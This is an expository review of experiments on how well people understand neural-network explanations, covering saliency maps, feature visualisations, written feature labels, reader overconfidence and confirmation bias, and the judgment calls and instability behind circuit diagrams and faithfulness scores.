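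Every group in this study had maps, so the results rank the three maps but don't show that any of them helped. The test images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the network, ResNet50, is right on about three-quarters of that collection. If the test images were typical, someone who always predicted that the network would be right would have been correct about three-quarters of the time.

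### Single units

It is fairer to test an explanation of one unit by whether it helps people predict when that unit will be active than by whether it reveals the whole network's answer. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) had people choose which of two photographs strongly activates a unit. People made the choice while looking at nine reference images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it least. For a unit that responds to suspension bridges, they might have to choose between a photograph of a bridge and one of a bowl of soup.

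In the main experiment by Borowski and colleagues, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time when the reference images were feature visualisations. They did better, at 92%, with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs.

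Guessing alone gives 50%, which makes these scores look better than they are. If people either know the answer or toss a coin, an accuracy of $a$ means that they know the answer in a share

$$k = 2a - 1$$

of the trials. An accuracy of 92% then corresponds to knowing the answer 84% of the time, and 82% corresponds to 64%.

Feature visualisations contain real information about a unit, but a handful of photographs contains more. Supporters of feature visualisation had hoped for the opposite, because a photograph of a bridge also shows water and sky, while a synthetic image should show only what activates the unit. The test images were also photographs, which arguably gave the photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a unit responds to natural images, which seems a reasonable answer.

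These are close to best-case results, because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range. People could also choose correctly by noticing a resemblance, without any idea of what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues looked at the difficult units and were often surprised that participants had picked the right image.

A more demanding task is to predict which part of a photograph a unit responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested this by showing people a photograph that strongly activated a unit and two copies of it, each with a square patch over a different area. People had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, a patch over the head should reduce the activation more than one over the grass.

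Online participants were right about 67% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% of the time with no reference images. They could do better than chance without reference images because the patch that hides the main object is often the one that matters. Ordinary photographs worked about as well as visualisations, and so did photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, even though these practically showed the answer. The researchers had placed the two patches where their effects differed most, so a typical pair would presumably be harder to judge.

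People who can recognise which images activate a unit may have only a vague idea of which part of the image is responsible. Someone who has seen many photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge that activate a unit can easily pick out another, but may not know whether the unit responds to the towers, the cables or the orange paint.

Both experiments used InceptionV1, a network from 2014. Later networks might be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so each could specialise in one thing, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on nine image networks with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers in the forced-choice task,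 covering 767 units.

Accuracy with ordinary photographs was around 80% for all nine networks. None was easier to read than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Feature visualisations were always less useful than photographs. They helped more with a network trained to resist adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool it, but photographs still worked much better. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme test photographs, accuracy fell sharply, so the 80% describes how well people can read a unit at its clearest. The study can't settle how scale affects the interpretations people make now, because its networks were tiny compared with today's language models and it examined units rather than features.

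### Choosing between similar texts

For language-model features, the equivalent test is whether a written explanation helps people predict which text activates the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this test in *SAEExplainer* to evaluate a language model they had trained to describe features. The model first learned from existing explanations on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature dashboards. It then wrote several candidate explanations for each feature, and another model wrote short texts to fit each one. Further training favoured the explanations whose texts activated the feature most.

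Three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read an explanation and two texts on similar subjects, then chose the text they thought activated the feature. One text activated it strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. They didn't know which system had written the explanation. Someone who guessed would average 25 out of 50. The last column applies the correction for guessing.

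| Source of the explanation | Average correct (of 50) | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 49% |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 27% |
| Neuronpedia's default | 31.00 | 24% |

Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. GPT-4o-mini wrote Neuronpedia's default explanations, and is older and smaller than the other two models that wrote explanations for the site.

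The similar text makes this test much harder. One feature was active on code and comments about the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia's explanation mentioned coding syntax and web development, while SAEExplainer's named Dart and one of its libraries. If people had to choose between a text about Dart and a soup recipe, either explanation would be enough. If the alternative were a text about HTML, Neuronpedia's explanation would probably lead them to choose the HTML text. Including a similar text that doesn't activate the feature therefore tests whether the explanation is too broad, which people can't tell from a page of top examples.

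The large gap between the best and worst explanations is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap of three between SAEExplainer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be, because only 50 features were tested. He and colleagues report only average scores for the three annotators, so we don't know how much the annotators agreed. No one judged the pairs without an explanation. People might score above 25 without one by picking whichever text seems more distinctive. If so, the lowest-scoring explanations may have helped little or not at all.

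The activating text in each pair was also a strong example, which suits explanations trained to produce strong activation. He and colleagues found signs of a drawback to this training. When their model chose from more candidates, its explanations became better at producing text that activated the feature, but worse at identifying the feature's effect on the model's output. An explanation could therefore do very well in the human test by describing a narrow set of strong examples. To test this, researchers would need to include texts that activate the feature weakly.

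### What a good prediction supports

A poor score doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful but too complicated for anyone to use. If people without the explanation do worse, a good score shows that the explanation helped people predict the network on inputs like those in the test.

A person who predicts a network's answers well on one kind of input can still do badly on another. Suppose every cat in the test photographs has a watermark, as in the pictures Google PAIR used to train its faulty classifier. A reader who thinks the classifier relies on whiskers and pointed ears, rather than the watermark, will predict its answers to these photographs well but will be wrong about nearly every cat without a watermark. More test photographs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the mistake.

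To see how much this matters, let $a$ be the reader's accuracy on the kinds of input in the test. Suppose that a share $u$ of the inputs in real use are of other kinds, on which the reader's accuracy is $b$. The reader's overall accuracy is then

$$(1-u)\,a + u\,b$$

If prediction accuracy on tested inputs ($a$) is 95% and the untested share of inputs ($u$) is 20%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%, because the test doesn't measure accuracy on the untested inputs ($b$). In a safety audit, the untested inputs may matter most.

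Readers can also predict when a feature will activate without knowing how it affects the network's output. He and colleagues tested explanations of features at different depths of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. Late in the network, the explanations were still good for predicting which text would activate a feature, but they became worse for identifying the feature's effect. To test this, the researchers amplified the feature and asked a language model to use the explanation to pick out the resulting text from three sets.

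A person can predict a network's answers perfectly without knowing how it computes them. For example, a model that adds numbers with a lookup table and one that uses trigonometry will both answer 5 when asked for 2 + 3, and anyone who can add will predict both answers correctly.

Predictions about interventions can distinguish between these explanations, so the experiment with patches tested understanding better than the choice between two photographs did. If the adding model uses a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair of numbers, disabling one entry should make only one sum wrong. If many sums go wrong, the reader has probably misunderstood the mechanism, even if they had predicted every answer correctly before.

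## Does expectation steer readers, and do they know when they are wrong?

A reader who has misunderstood a network may never find out, because the misunderstanding affects what they look at next and how they interpret it. People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe and to interpret unclear evidence as support for it, which is called *confirmation bias*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on reverse-engineering networks, warns that confirmation bias and cherry-picking can lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model.

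### How a wrong label survives

Suppose a reader decides early that a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, when it actually responds to San Francisco landmarks in general. Confirmation bias could sustain this mistake in three ways.

Expectation can affect which examples a reader opens. The reader might collect texts about the bridge and check whether the feature is active on them. It will be active on nearly all of them, which will seem to support the label. But the correct label predicts the same results, so these checks can't show which label is right. A passage about Alcatraz could, but a reader thinking about bridges has no particular reason to look for one.

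Readers can also go wrong by treating ambiguous text as support for a label. Suppose a clear mention of the bridge is twice as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong, while a vague snippet, such as one about fog over the bay, is equally likely either way. A careful reader would double the odds on the label after each clear snippet and leave them unchanged after each vague one. A reader who mistakes vague snippets for clear ones would go from even odds to 1,024 to 1 after ten vague snippets, even though those snippets provide no evidence either way.

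Explanations leave out a lot, and readers can fill the gaps with what they expect. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) cites two studies in which people saw explanations of single predictions and drew conclusions about the whole model. Readers could make the same mistake with an attribution graph, since it covers only one prompt. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) suggests identifying what an explanation leaves unspecified and adding a complementary one.

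Finally, readers can mislead themselves by stopping as soon as a label seems to fit. Suppose the bridge label fits 60% of the snippets that activate the feature. If a reader decides in advance to check three random snippets, the label will fit all three only 22% of the time. If the reader instead keeps checking until the label fits three in a row, dismissing earlier misfits as noise, they will find such a run within ten snippets about 70% of the time.

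In most experiments, the researchers choose the examples and how many each person sees. The results therefore mostly show how people interpret the examples they are given, and provide little evidence about how people search for examples or when they stop.

### Accepting wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation for image classifiers on 950 online workers, 50 in each of 19 studies. Two of them, GradCAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. The other two, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, match parts of the photograph, such as a wing, to similar-looking patches from training photographs. Most of the photographs showed bird species that few people can identify, and the researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

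In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct.

| Explanation | Photographs | Correct predictions people accepted | Wrong predictions people accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GradCAM | Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 1.08 |
| BagNet | Birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 1.31 |
| ProtoPNet | Birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 1.37 |
| ProtoTree | Birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 1.05 |
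| GradCAM | Everyday objects | 70.8% | 55.2% | 1.28 |
| BagNet | Everyday objects | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.02 |

A person's acceptance should multiply the odds that the prediction is correct by the ratio. Even with ProtoPNet, which did best, acceptance would only raise a 50% chance of being correct to 58%.

Kim and colleagues plausibly attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But people who couldn't tell right predictions from wrong ones might also accept most of them because they sensibly assume that classifiers are usually right. The study shows that the explanations gave people little help in spotting errors. It can't show that the explanations made people more accepting, because it had no group without them. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions.

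In another task, people saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the classifier had identified the bird correctly, people chose correctly 71% of the time with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. The heatmaps were less useful when the classifier had made a mistake. People then chose correctly 26% of the time with GradCAM and 32% with BagNet.

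Kim and colleagues also told people what was in the photographs of everyday objects. When the classifier was right, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 49% with GradCAM and from 38% to 35% with BagNet. With 50 people in each group, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that expectation misled people. If the drop was real, one possible reason is that people who knew what the object was preferred heatmaps that covered it neatly, even though this was a poor guide to the right answer.

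*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a different test, objects that HIVE asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the activation values that many methods like ProtoPNet use to reach a decision. These criticisms of the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results are reasonable, but they matter less for the heatmaps.

Participants still valued the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were about 6 points more accurate for low-risk uses and about 11 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

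### Data scientists and the spike at 38

People who build models for a living might be harder to mislead. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work. They then built six such problems into an exercise with 1994 census data, in which a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The model learned that 38-year-olds were unusually likely to be high earners, so its chart for age had a spike at 38.

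Eleven data scientists then worked through the exercise while the researchers watched. Six used charts from a model simple enough to draw as one curve per input, and the other five used SHAP, a popular tool that splits a prediction into contributions from each input. The researchers asked directly about each problem area, such as the relationship between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

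On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Most of their successes came on two questions that needed little investigation: whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and whether anyone could improve the model by studying 20 of its mistakes. The other four problems were faults in the data, which participants noticed in only 11 of 44 opportunities. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

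Some participants saw the evidence and explained it away. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on the data, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and concluded "All's good!" But the test used the same altered ages as the model, so it was unlikely to expose the fault. Several participants also trusted the tools partly because they were publicly available and popular.

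Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and tools. About half saw the normal charts. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the input names on the charts so that the least important inputs appeared most important.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had noticed something. But they were about as confident as the others that they understood the explanations and that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to put the model into use. Across the survey, about two-thirds of people leaned towards using it.

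One person who saw a scrambled SHAP chart concluded that a college education, a full-time job and a spouse go with a high income, which "makes actual sense". The conclusion is sensible, but anyone could have reached it without the chart. Leavitt and Morcos made a similar point when they compared inspection to a Rorschach test.

Many people also didn't know what the score on each chart's axis meant. At most 5.6% could explain it accurately for any of the charts, and around half misunderstood it completely.

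People who felt surer that they understood the charts still tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model, but experience correlated only weakly with doubt about the explanations, at 0.17. One person with two months of experience worried about the spike, while another with four years saw no red flags in a scrambled chart.

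### Measuring overconfidence

*Overconfidence* is the difference between how sure people are, on average, and how often they are right. Suppose a reader makes $n$ readings. For reading $i$, let $c_i$ be the probability the reader gives of being right, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the reading is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

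For example, a reader labels ten features and is 90% sure of five labels and 70% sure of the other five, for an average confidence of 80%. If six labels are right, the reader is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

A reader can also have an overconfidence score of zero and still be badly calibrated. Suppose someone is 90% sure of five labels and gets three right, and is 50% sure of five others and gets four right. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so their score is zero. But anyone who used only the labels this reader was surest of would be wrong 40% of the time.

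The data scientists' confidence rating of 5.6 out of 7 can't be used in this formula because it doesn't correspond to a known probability. Most studies of explanations use similar scales, which can show whether an explanation makes people more confident without making them more accurate, but can't measure overconfidence directly.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A good way to test this is to give some people a worthless explanation. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs of their faces. Some participants also saw a model's guess, and some of these saw a saliency map with it. The model was always the same, but there were three kinds of map.

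The good maps came from the model itself and mostly highlighted eyes and wrinkles. The spurious maps came from another model, trained on photographs whose backgrounds the researchers had made lighter or darker according to the person's age. They often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random maps highlighted patches near the border of the photograph, regardless of its content.

People who worked alone were wrong by an average of 10.0 years, and those who saw the model's guess were wrong by 8.4. The average error was 8.0 years for people who also saw good maps, 8.5 with spurious maps and 8.7 with random maps. None of these differed significantly from the error with the model's guess alone. The faulty maps didn't significantly reduce trust either, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. People rated the explanations for how clear and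 reasonable they were, giving the good maps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious maps 5.05 and the random maps 4.71.

The study had enough participants to reliably detect a one-year difference in accuracy, but it could have missed smaller ones. For trust, the results don't rule out that random maps moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's. People may also have had good reason to ignore a bad map. One participant noticed that the model seemed poor at recognising faces, but went along with it because the ages sounded right.

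The good maps may not have been very good either. Chu and colleagues made them with integrated gradients and ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues had found that such maps stay similar to the originals even when much of the network has random weights, so it is not surprising that people rated the good and spurious maps similarly. The rating for the random maps is harder to explain, since those maps highlighted the background and people still rated them above the middle of the scale. Another group saw no maps, but the researchers introduced the model to them as a fallible teammate called Pat. Their average error was 8.0 years, the same as with good maps.

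In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 online workers bar charts meant to show which features most affected two models' predictions of Airbnb prices. They asked the workers which model would be more accurate in practice. As a baseline, some workers saw charts of random numbers, and they chose correctly 54.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

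The participants probably hadn't found anything in the charts. Their accuracy was 49.5% in the version with fewer inputs and 60.2% in the version with more. Each page also showed how far off the models' predictions were for one listing. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten examples in one version and six of ten in the other. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people did this, against their instructions, but say confirming it would take another experiment.

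People were right 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts, which is 11.6 points better than guessing but only 6.8 points better than with random charts. With charts for ridge regression, a simple model, they were right only 50.9% of the time. That is no better than with random charts, even though the ridge charts show the exact weights the model uses.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) measured both accuracy and confidence, but its readers were two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so it is direct evidence about machine readers and only suggestive about people. It also concerns explanations of tabular data. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and the readers judged how wrong each forecast was by choosing one of four ranges. They always saw the forecast's inputs, its SHAP values and the forecasting model's overall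 performance. In some trials they also saw a written explanation, either of the same forecast or of a different one.

Accuracy was 0.450 without text, 0.479 with the real text and 0.458 with the mismatched text. Average confidence on a 1-to-5 scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real text and no text | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.002) |
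| Mismatched text and no text | Not significant | Just short of significant (p = 0.051) |
| Real text and mismatched text | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.12) |

Lukassen and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that adding text raised confidence whatever the text said. The effect of mismatched text narrowly missed significance, and the lack of a significant difference between real and mismatched text doesn't show that they had the same effect. The increase in confidence was also small, and in another of their experiments, adding real text to the same information didn't raise confidence significantly.

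In a further experiment, the researchers corrupted the inputs to some forecasts, which made those forecasts unreliable, and asked the readers which ones to trust. The readers caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without text, but only 15% with text that faithfully described how the model had used the corrupted inputs, a significant drop. With text, they also wrongly rejected fewer of the sound forecasts, 2% instead of 5%, although that difference could be due to chance. The text seems to have made the readers more willing to accept any forecast they saw.

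Explanations don't always make people more confident. The saliency maps tested by Alqaraawi and colleagues made people slightly more accurate but no more confident (p = 0.770), whereas a worthless but persuasive explanation would raise confidence without improving accuracy. However, the study could easily have missed a small effect on confidence, because it had only about 16 people in each of four groups and measured confidence on a four-point scale.

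### The feeling of understanding

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation helped them understand a model. The answers are hard to trust because of what the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found that people overestimate how well they understand things like crossbows and tides, and lower their estimates when they have to explain how these things work.

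Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, list four likely reasons people overestimate their understanding. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They assume that because they can name a system's parts, they know how it works. Explanations of complicated subjects have no obvious end, so people can't easily tell how much they are missing. Most people also get little practice explaining such subjects.

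Chromik and colleagues tested whether the illusion affects explanations of AI by showing people a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. A spreadsheet listed 16 loan requests, with colours showing how much each detail raised or lowered the predicted risk. Forty people, recruited through a university mailing list, took part by video call with a researcher, and 107 online workers took part alone. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage.

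| Stage | With a researcher | Online, alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test mostly asked people to predict the model's output for new loan requests. They did better than guessing, but had learned much less than they thought. Those with a researcher present averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online workers averaged 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

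Both groups got about two-thirds of the test questions wrong without realising how badly they were doing, and the test lowered their ratings of their own understanding only once they saw the results. By the end, 63% of the people with a researcher present and 72% of the online workers rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Writing down how the model worked lowered the ratings significantly in the group with a researcher, but had little effect on the online workers, who spent less time on it.

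The final drop may partly reflect disappointment, since people who have just seen a bad score might rate themselves too low. The earlier rise, from 4.33 to 4.75, may partly come from more time with the model, because everyone saw the predictions before the explanations. HIVE found a smaller drop in self-rated understanding, from 3.8 out of 5 after the task to 3.5 after participants saw their scores. Several participants said they had done worse than they expected, and none said they had done better.

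### From crowd workers to circuit readers

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and none of them read a feature dashboard or a circuit diagram. Kaur's data scientists were the closest to interpretability researchers, but they read charts of a model that predicts income from a short list of facts about a person.

None of these studies tested the effect of expectation directly, by telling two groups different stories about the same display and comparing what they saw in it. HIVE came closest when it told some people what was in the photographs, and that made no clear difference. So it is still unknown whether people who had been told a misleading story would still see structure as plain as Hooke's cells.

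The percentages are a poor guide to how well specialists judge explanations. A researcher who has used sparse autoencoders for years knows what a dashboard measures, whereas many of the data scientists couldn't explain an axis on their charts. A researcher can also spend a day on one circuit and change features in the model to test an idea, while an online worker gets a few minutes and a fixed set of pictures.

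The illusion of explanatory depth probably affects specialists too. Psychologists have found it with machines, natural phenomena and political questions, and its causes apply well to circuit diagrams. An attribution graph with boxes labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" and "San Francisco" gives readers names for the parts, and knowing the names may feel like knowing how the model gets from one to the other. Test results led people in Chromik's study to correct their estimates of their own understanding, but people who label features all day seldom get such results.

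Choosing examples and stopping early may bias specialists more than the participants in these experiments, because specialists decide which of several million features to open, which prompts to trace, and when to call a circuit finished. They also usually hope to find something, while an online worker has no stake in the result. This is an inference from how researchers work, and none of these experiments tested it.

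Blinding removes some of these opportunities. Adam Jermyn's blind scoring for *Towards Monosemanticity* kept him from favouring features over neurons, but his first idea about a unit could still have influenced how he interpreted the rest of its examples. It is reasonable to discount a specialist's confidence in an untested interpretation, but these studies don't show by how much.

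## How much of a circuit diagram is the reader's own work?

People who read circuit diagrams usually help to make them. A common example uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a language model should complete with "Austin". The finished diagram has boxes for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and readers conclude that the model recalls the state first and then its capital. That conclusion comes partly from the model and partly from decisions people made while drawing the diagram.

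### From Dallas to Austin

Someone first chooses the prompt, and the graph describes only that prompt. The prompt "Dallas is in a state whose capital is" would have its own graph, which might look quite different.

They also choose a dictionary, the set of features that can serve as nodes. Some researchers use the model's own neurons instead. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, made both kinds of graph for 100 prompts about capitals and had a language model sort the nodes into supernodes. It placed 60% of the features but only 22% of the neurons. For a prompt about Burlington, the feature graph had a supernode for Vermont and the neuron graph did not, so only the feature graph would suggest that the model recalls the state as an intermediate step.

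The pruning threshold determines how much of the graph readers see. For the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo (2026) kept 1,182 features in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, while Patel and colleagues kept 42. Both teams studied Gemma 2 2B, but with different dictionaries and thresholds.

The reader also has to label the features, and some in the Dallas graph are hard to label. In the version by Patel and colleagues, one feature is active mostly on "Dallas" but also, more weakly, on Texas and its counties. If a reader labels it "Texas" rather than "Dallas", the model will seem to recall the state earlier. Another feature is active on "capital" in texts about loans and investment. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that seems to detect the word "is" if you look only at the Dallas prompt. On other prompts, it was active on various small words just before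 "capital", so they labelled it "Say (capital)".

Grouping features into supernodes leaves even more room for judgment. Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever shared property is "important for the claim we are making about the mechanism". In a diagram of how a model recalls that Michael Jordan plays basketball, their "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy". Including it is defensible because the prompt doesn't mention synergy, but if the claim helps determine how features are grouped, a tidy grouping is weak evidence for that claim.

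Finally, someone decides which boxes and arrows to show and how to interpret them. In a public diagram of the Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia, a person grouped 21 features into five boxes. Birardi and Paulo calculate that 30% of the influence from the prompt's words on the answer passes through those features. Their software grouped 458 features into eight boxes, which account for 53%. "Dallas, Texas, Austin" may be a fair summary of both diagrams, but someone looking at the smaller one can't see what the other 70% of the influence does. Neither diagram explains why the model attends to "Dallas" when it reaches the end of the sentence, because attribution graphs take the model's attention as given.

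### Changing the settings

The pruning threshold is the easiest of these choices to study, because software can prune the same graph many times. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned graphs from two small language models using nine combinations of node and edge thresholds. On average, two versions of the same graph shared only about a third of their combined edges. The overlap was low partly by design, because some combinations paired a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and others did the reverse.

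The edges that survived every setting formed a consensus circuit about one-fortieth the size of the union of all the versions. That ratio depends heavily on the settings, because one very strict setting shrinks the consensus and one very loose setting enlarges the union. A more useful figure is the consensus circuit's share of the total edge strength in the full graph, which was over 80%. The threshold therefore mostly affects a large number of weak edges, so it matters less to a reader who cares only about the main route from Dallas to Austin.

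Parekh also copied the activations of the consensus nodes from one prompt into another with a different answer. This moved the output 57% as far towards the first prompt's answer as copying all the nodes in the union did. Copying the same number of random nodes moved it 20% as far. So the consensus identifies nodes that matter to the output. But every version used the same dictionary, so a distortion in the dictionary could appear whatever the threshold. For example, if the stand-in model has broken a helix of numbers into a lookup table, the lookup table could appear in every version.

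Older methods have a similar problem even though they involve no labels or boxes. They look for important connections between a model's own components, usually averaged over many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much two such circuits, $A$ and $B$, overlap:

$$J = \frac{\text{connections in both } A \text{ and } B}{\text{connections in } A \text{ or } B \text{ or both}}$$

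The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 when Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts at random from the same collection, and 0.80 when they reworded them. Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, Llama 3.2 1B had to complete a range of years with a later year. One version of the method found 28 connections and another found 10, but only three were shared, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about 20% of the prompts, so this test gives no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if redrawing the prompts gives an average overlap above 0.8.

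Some of this instability comes from the methods and can be reduced. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a better way to score connections, which made circuits at least as stable as before when they redrew the prompts. Wording was a harder problem. They traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which GPT-2 had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common.

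This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.80 for reworded prompts, but Méloux and colleagues didn't reword the prompts for the verb task. They also averaged over many prompts, which could hide differences between templates. Wu and colleagues say finding one circuit for a whole task may be challenging, while the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says it is impossible. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because the models were small and the tasks simple. Still, the result is a reason not to generalise from one sentence about Dallas. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

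### Scoring a circuit

Researchers often test whether a circuit is sufficient by disabling everything outside it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) applied several versions of this test to a well-known circuit in GPT-2. The circuit supposedly completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the answer is Mary. The score is the share of the model's preference for Mary over John that remains when the rest of the model is disabled.

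The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they disabled components or the connections between them, and whether they did so at every word or only at some. They also varied whether the replacement activations were averages or came from another sentence. Depending on the version, the score ranged from below 0%, where the circuit's output favored John, to above 100%, where it favored Mary more strongly than the whole model's output did.

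These versions partly measure different things. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries, including that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with an average over similar sentences removes only the information about which name it should be. Miller and colleagues confirmed that this choice matters in tiny networks built to run known programs. Three circuit-finding methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but that circuit had been defined using a different way of disabling connections. When the researchers used the same way for both, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

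Scores for single prompts were even more erratic, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues have a convincing explanation for such extremes. They define the score as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{change in the circuit's output}}{\text{change in the full model's output}}$$

where the change is between two versions of a prompt with different answers. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the score is 500%, although the two differ by only 0.04. The worst scores in their experiments mostly came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed. This makes the extremes less worrying, but it doesn't explain why changing the test moved the median score for the GPT-2 circuit so much.

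### More than one correct diagram

Even if everyone agreed on the settings and the test, several diagrams could pass. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* if even unlimited data could not determine its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether explanations of networks have this problem. They trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are at least two natural ways to do this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. The other is to check separately whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

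| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | Output |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, all consistent with its activations.

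They then used interventions to test the two methods in the table. They changed an intermediate step, such as "only A", made the matching change to the neurons, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. Both methods passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons. A researcher who had thought of only one method could have found it, confirmed it with interventions and reasonably stopped there.

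A network with two yes-or-no inputs is an extreme case, because two methods can differ on only four input combinations. Many of the explanations also differ only in which neurons carry out the same steps. But the median number of circuit readings grew with the size of the network, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when the network had to learn several tasks at once, so a language model, which learns a huge number of tasks, might have fewer alternatives than its size suggests. Nobody has been able to count them. Non-identifiability could explain the unstable circuits in real models, but so could ordinary noise.

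One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This response is reasonable when someone has tested the predictions that matter. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried, where two equally good explanations might lead to different predictions.

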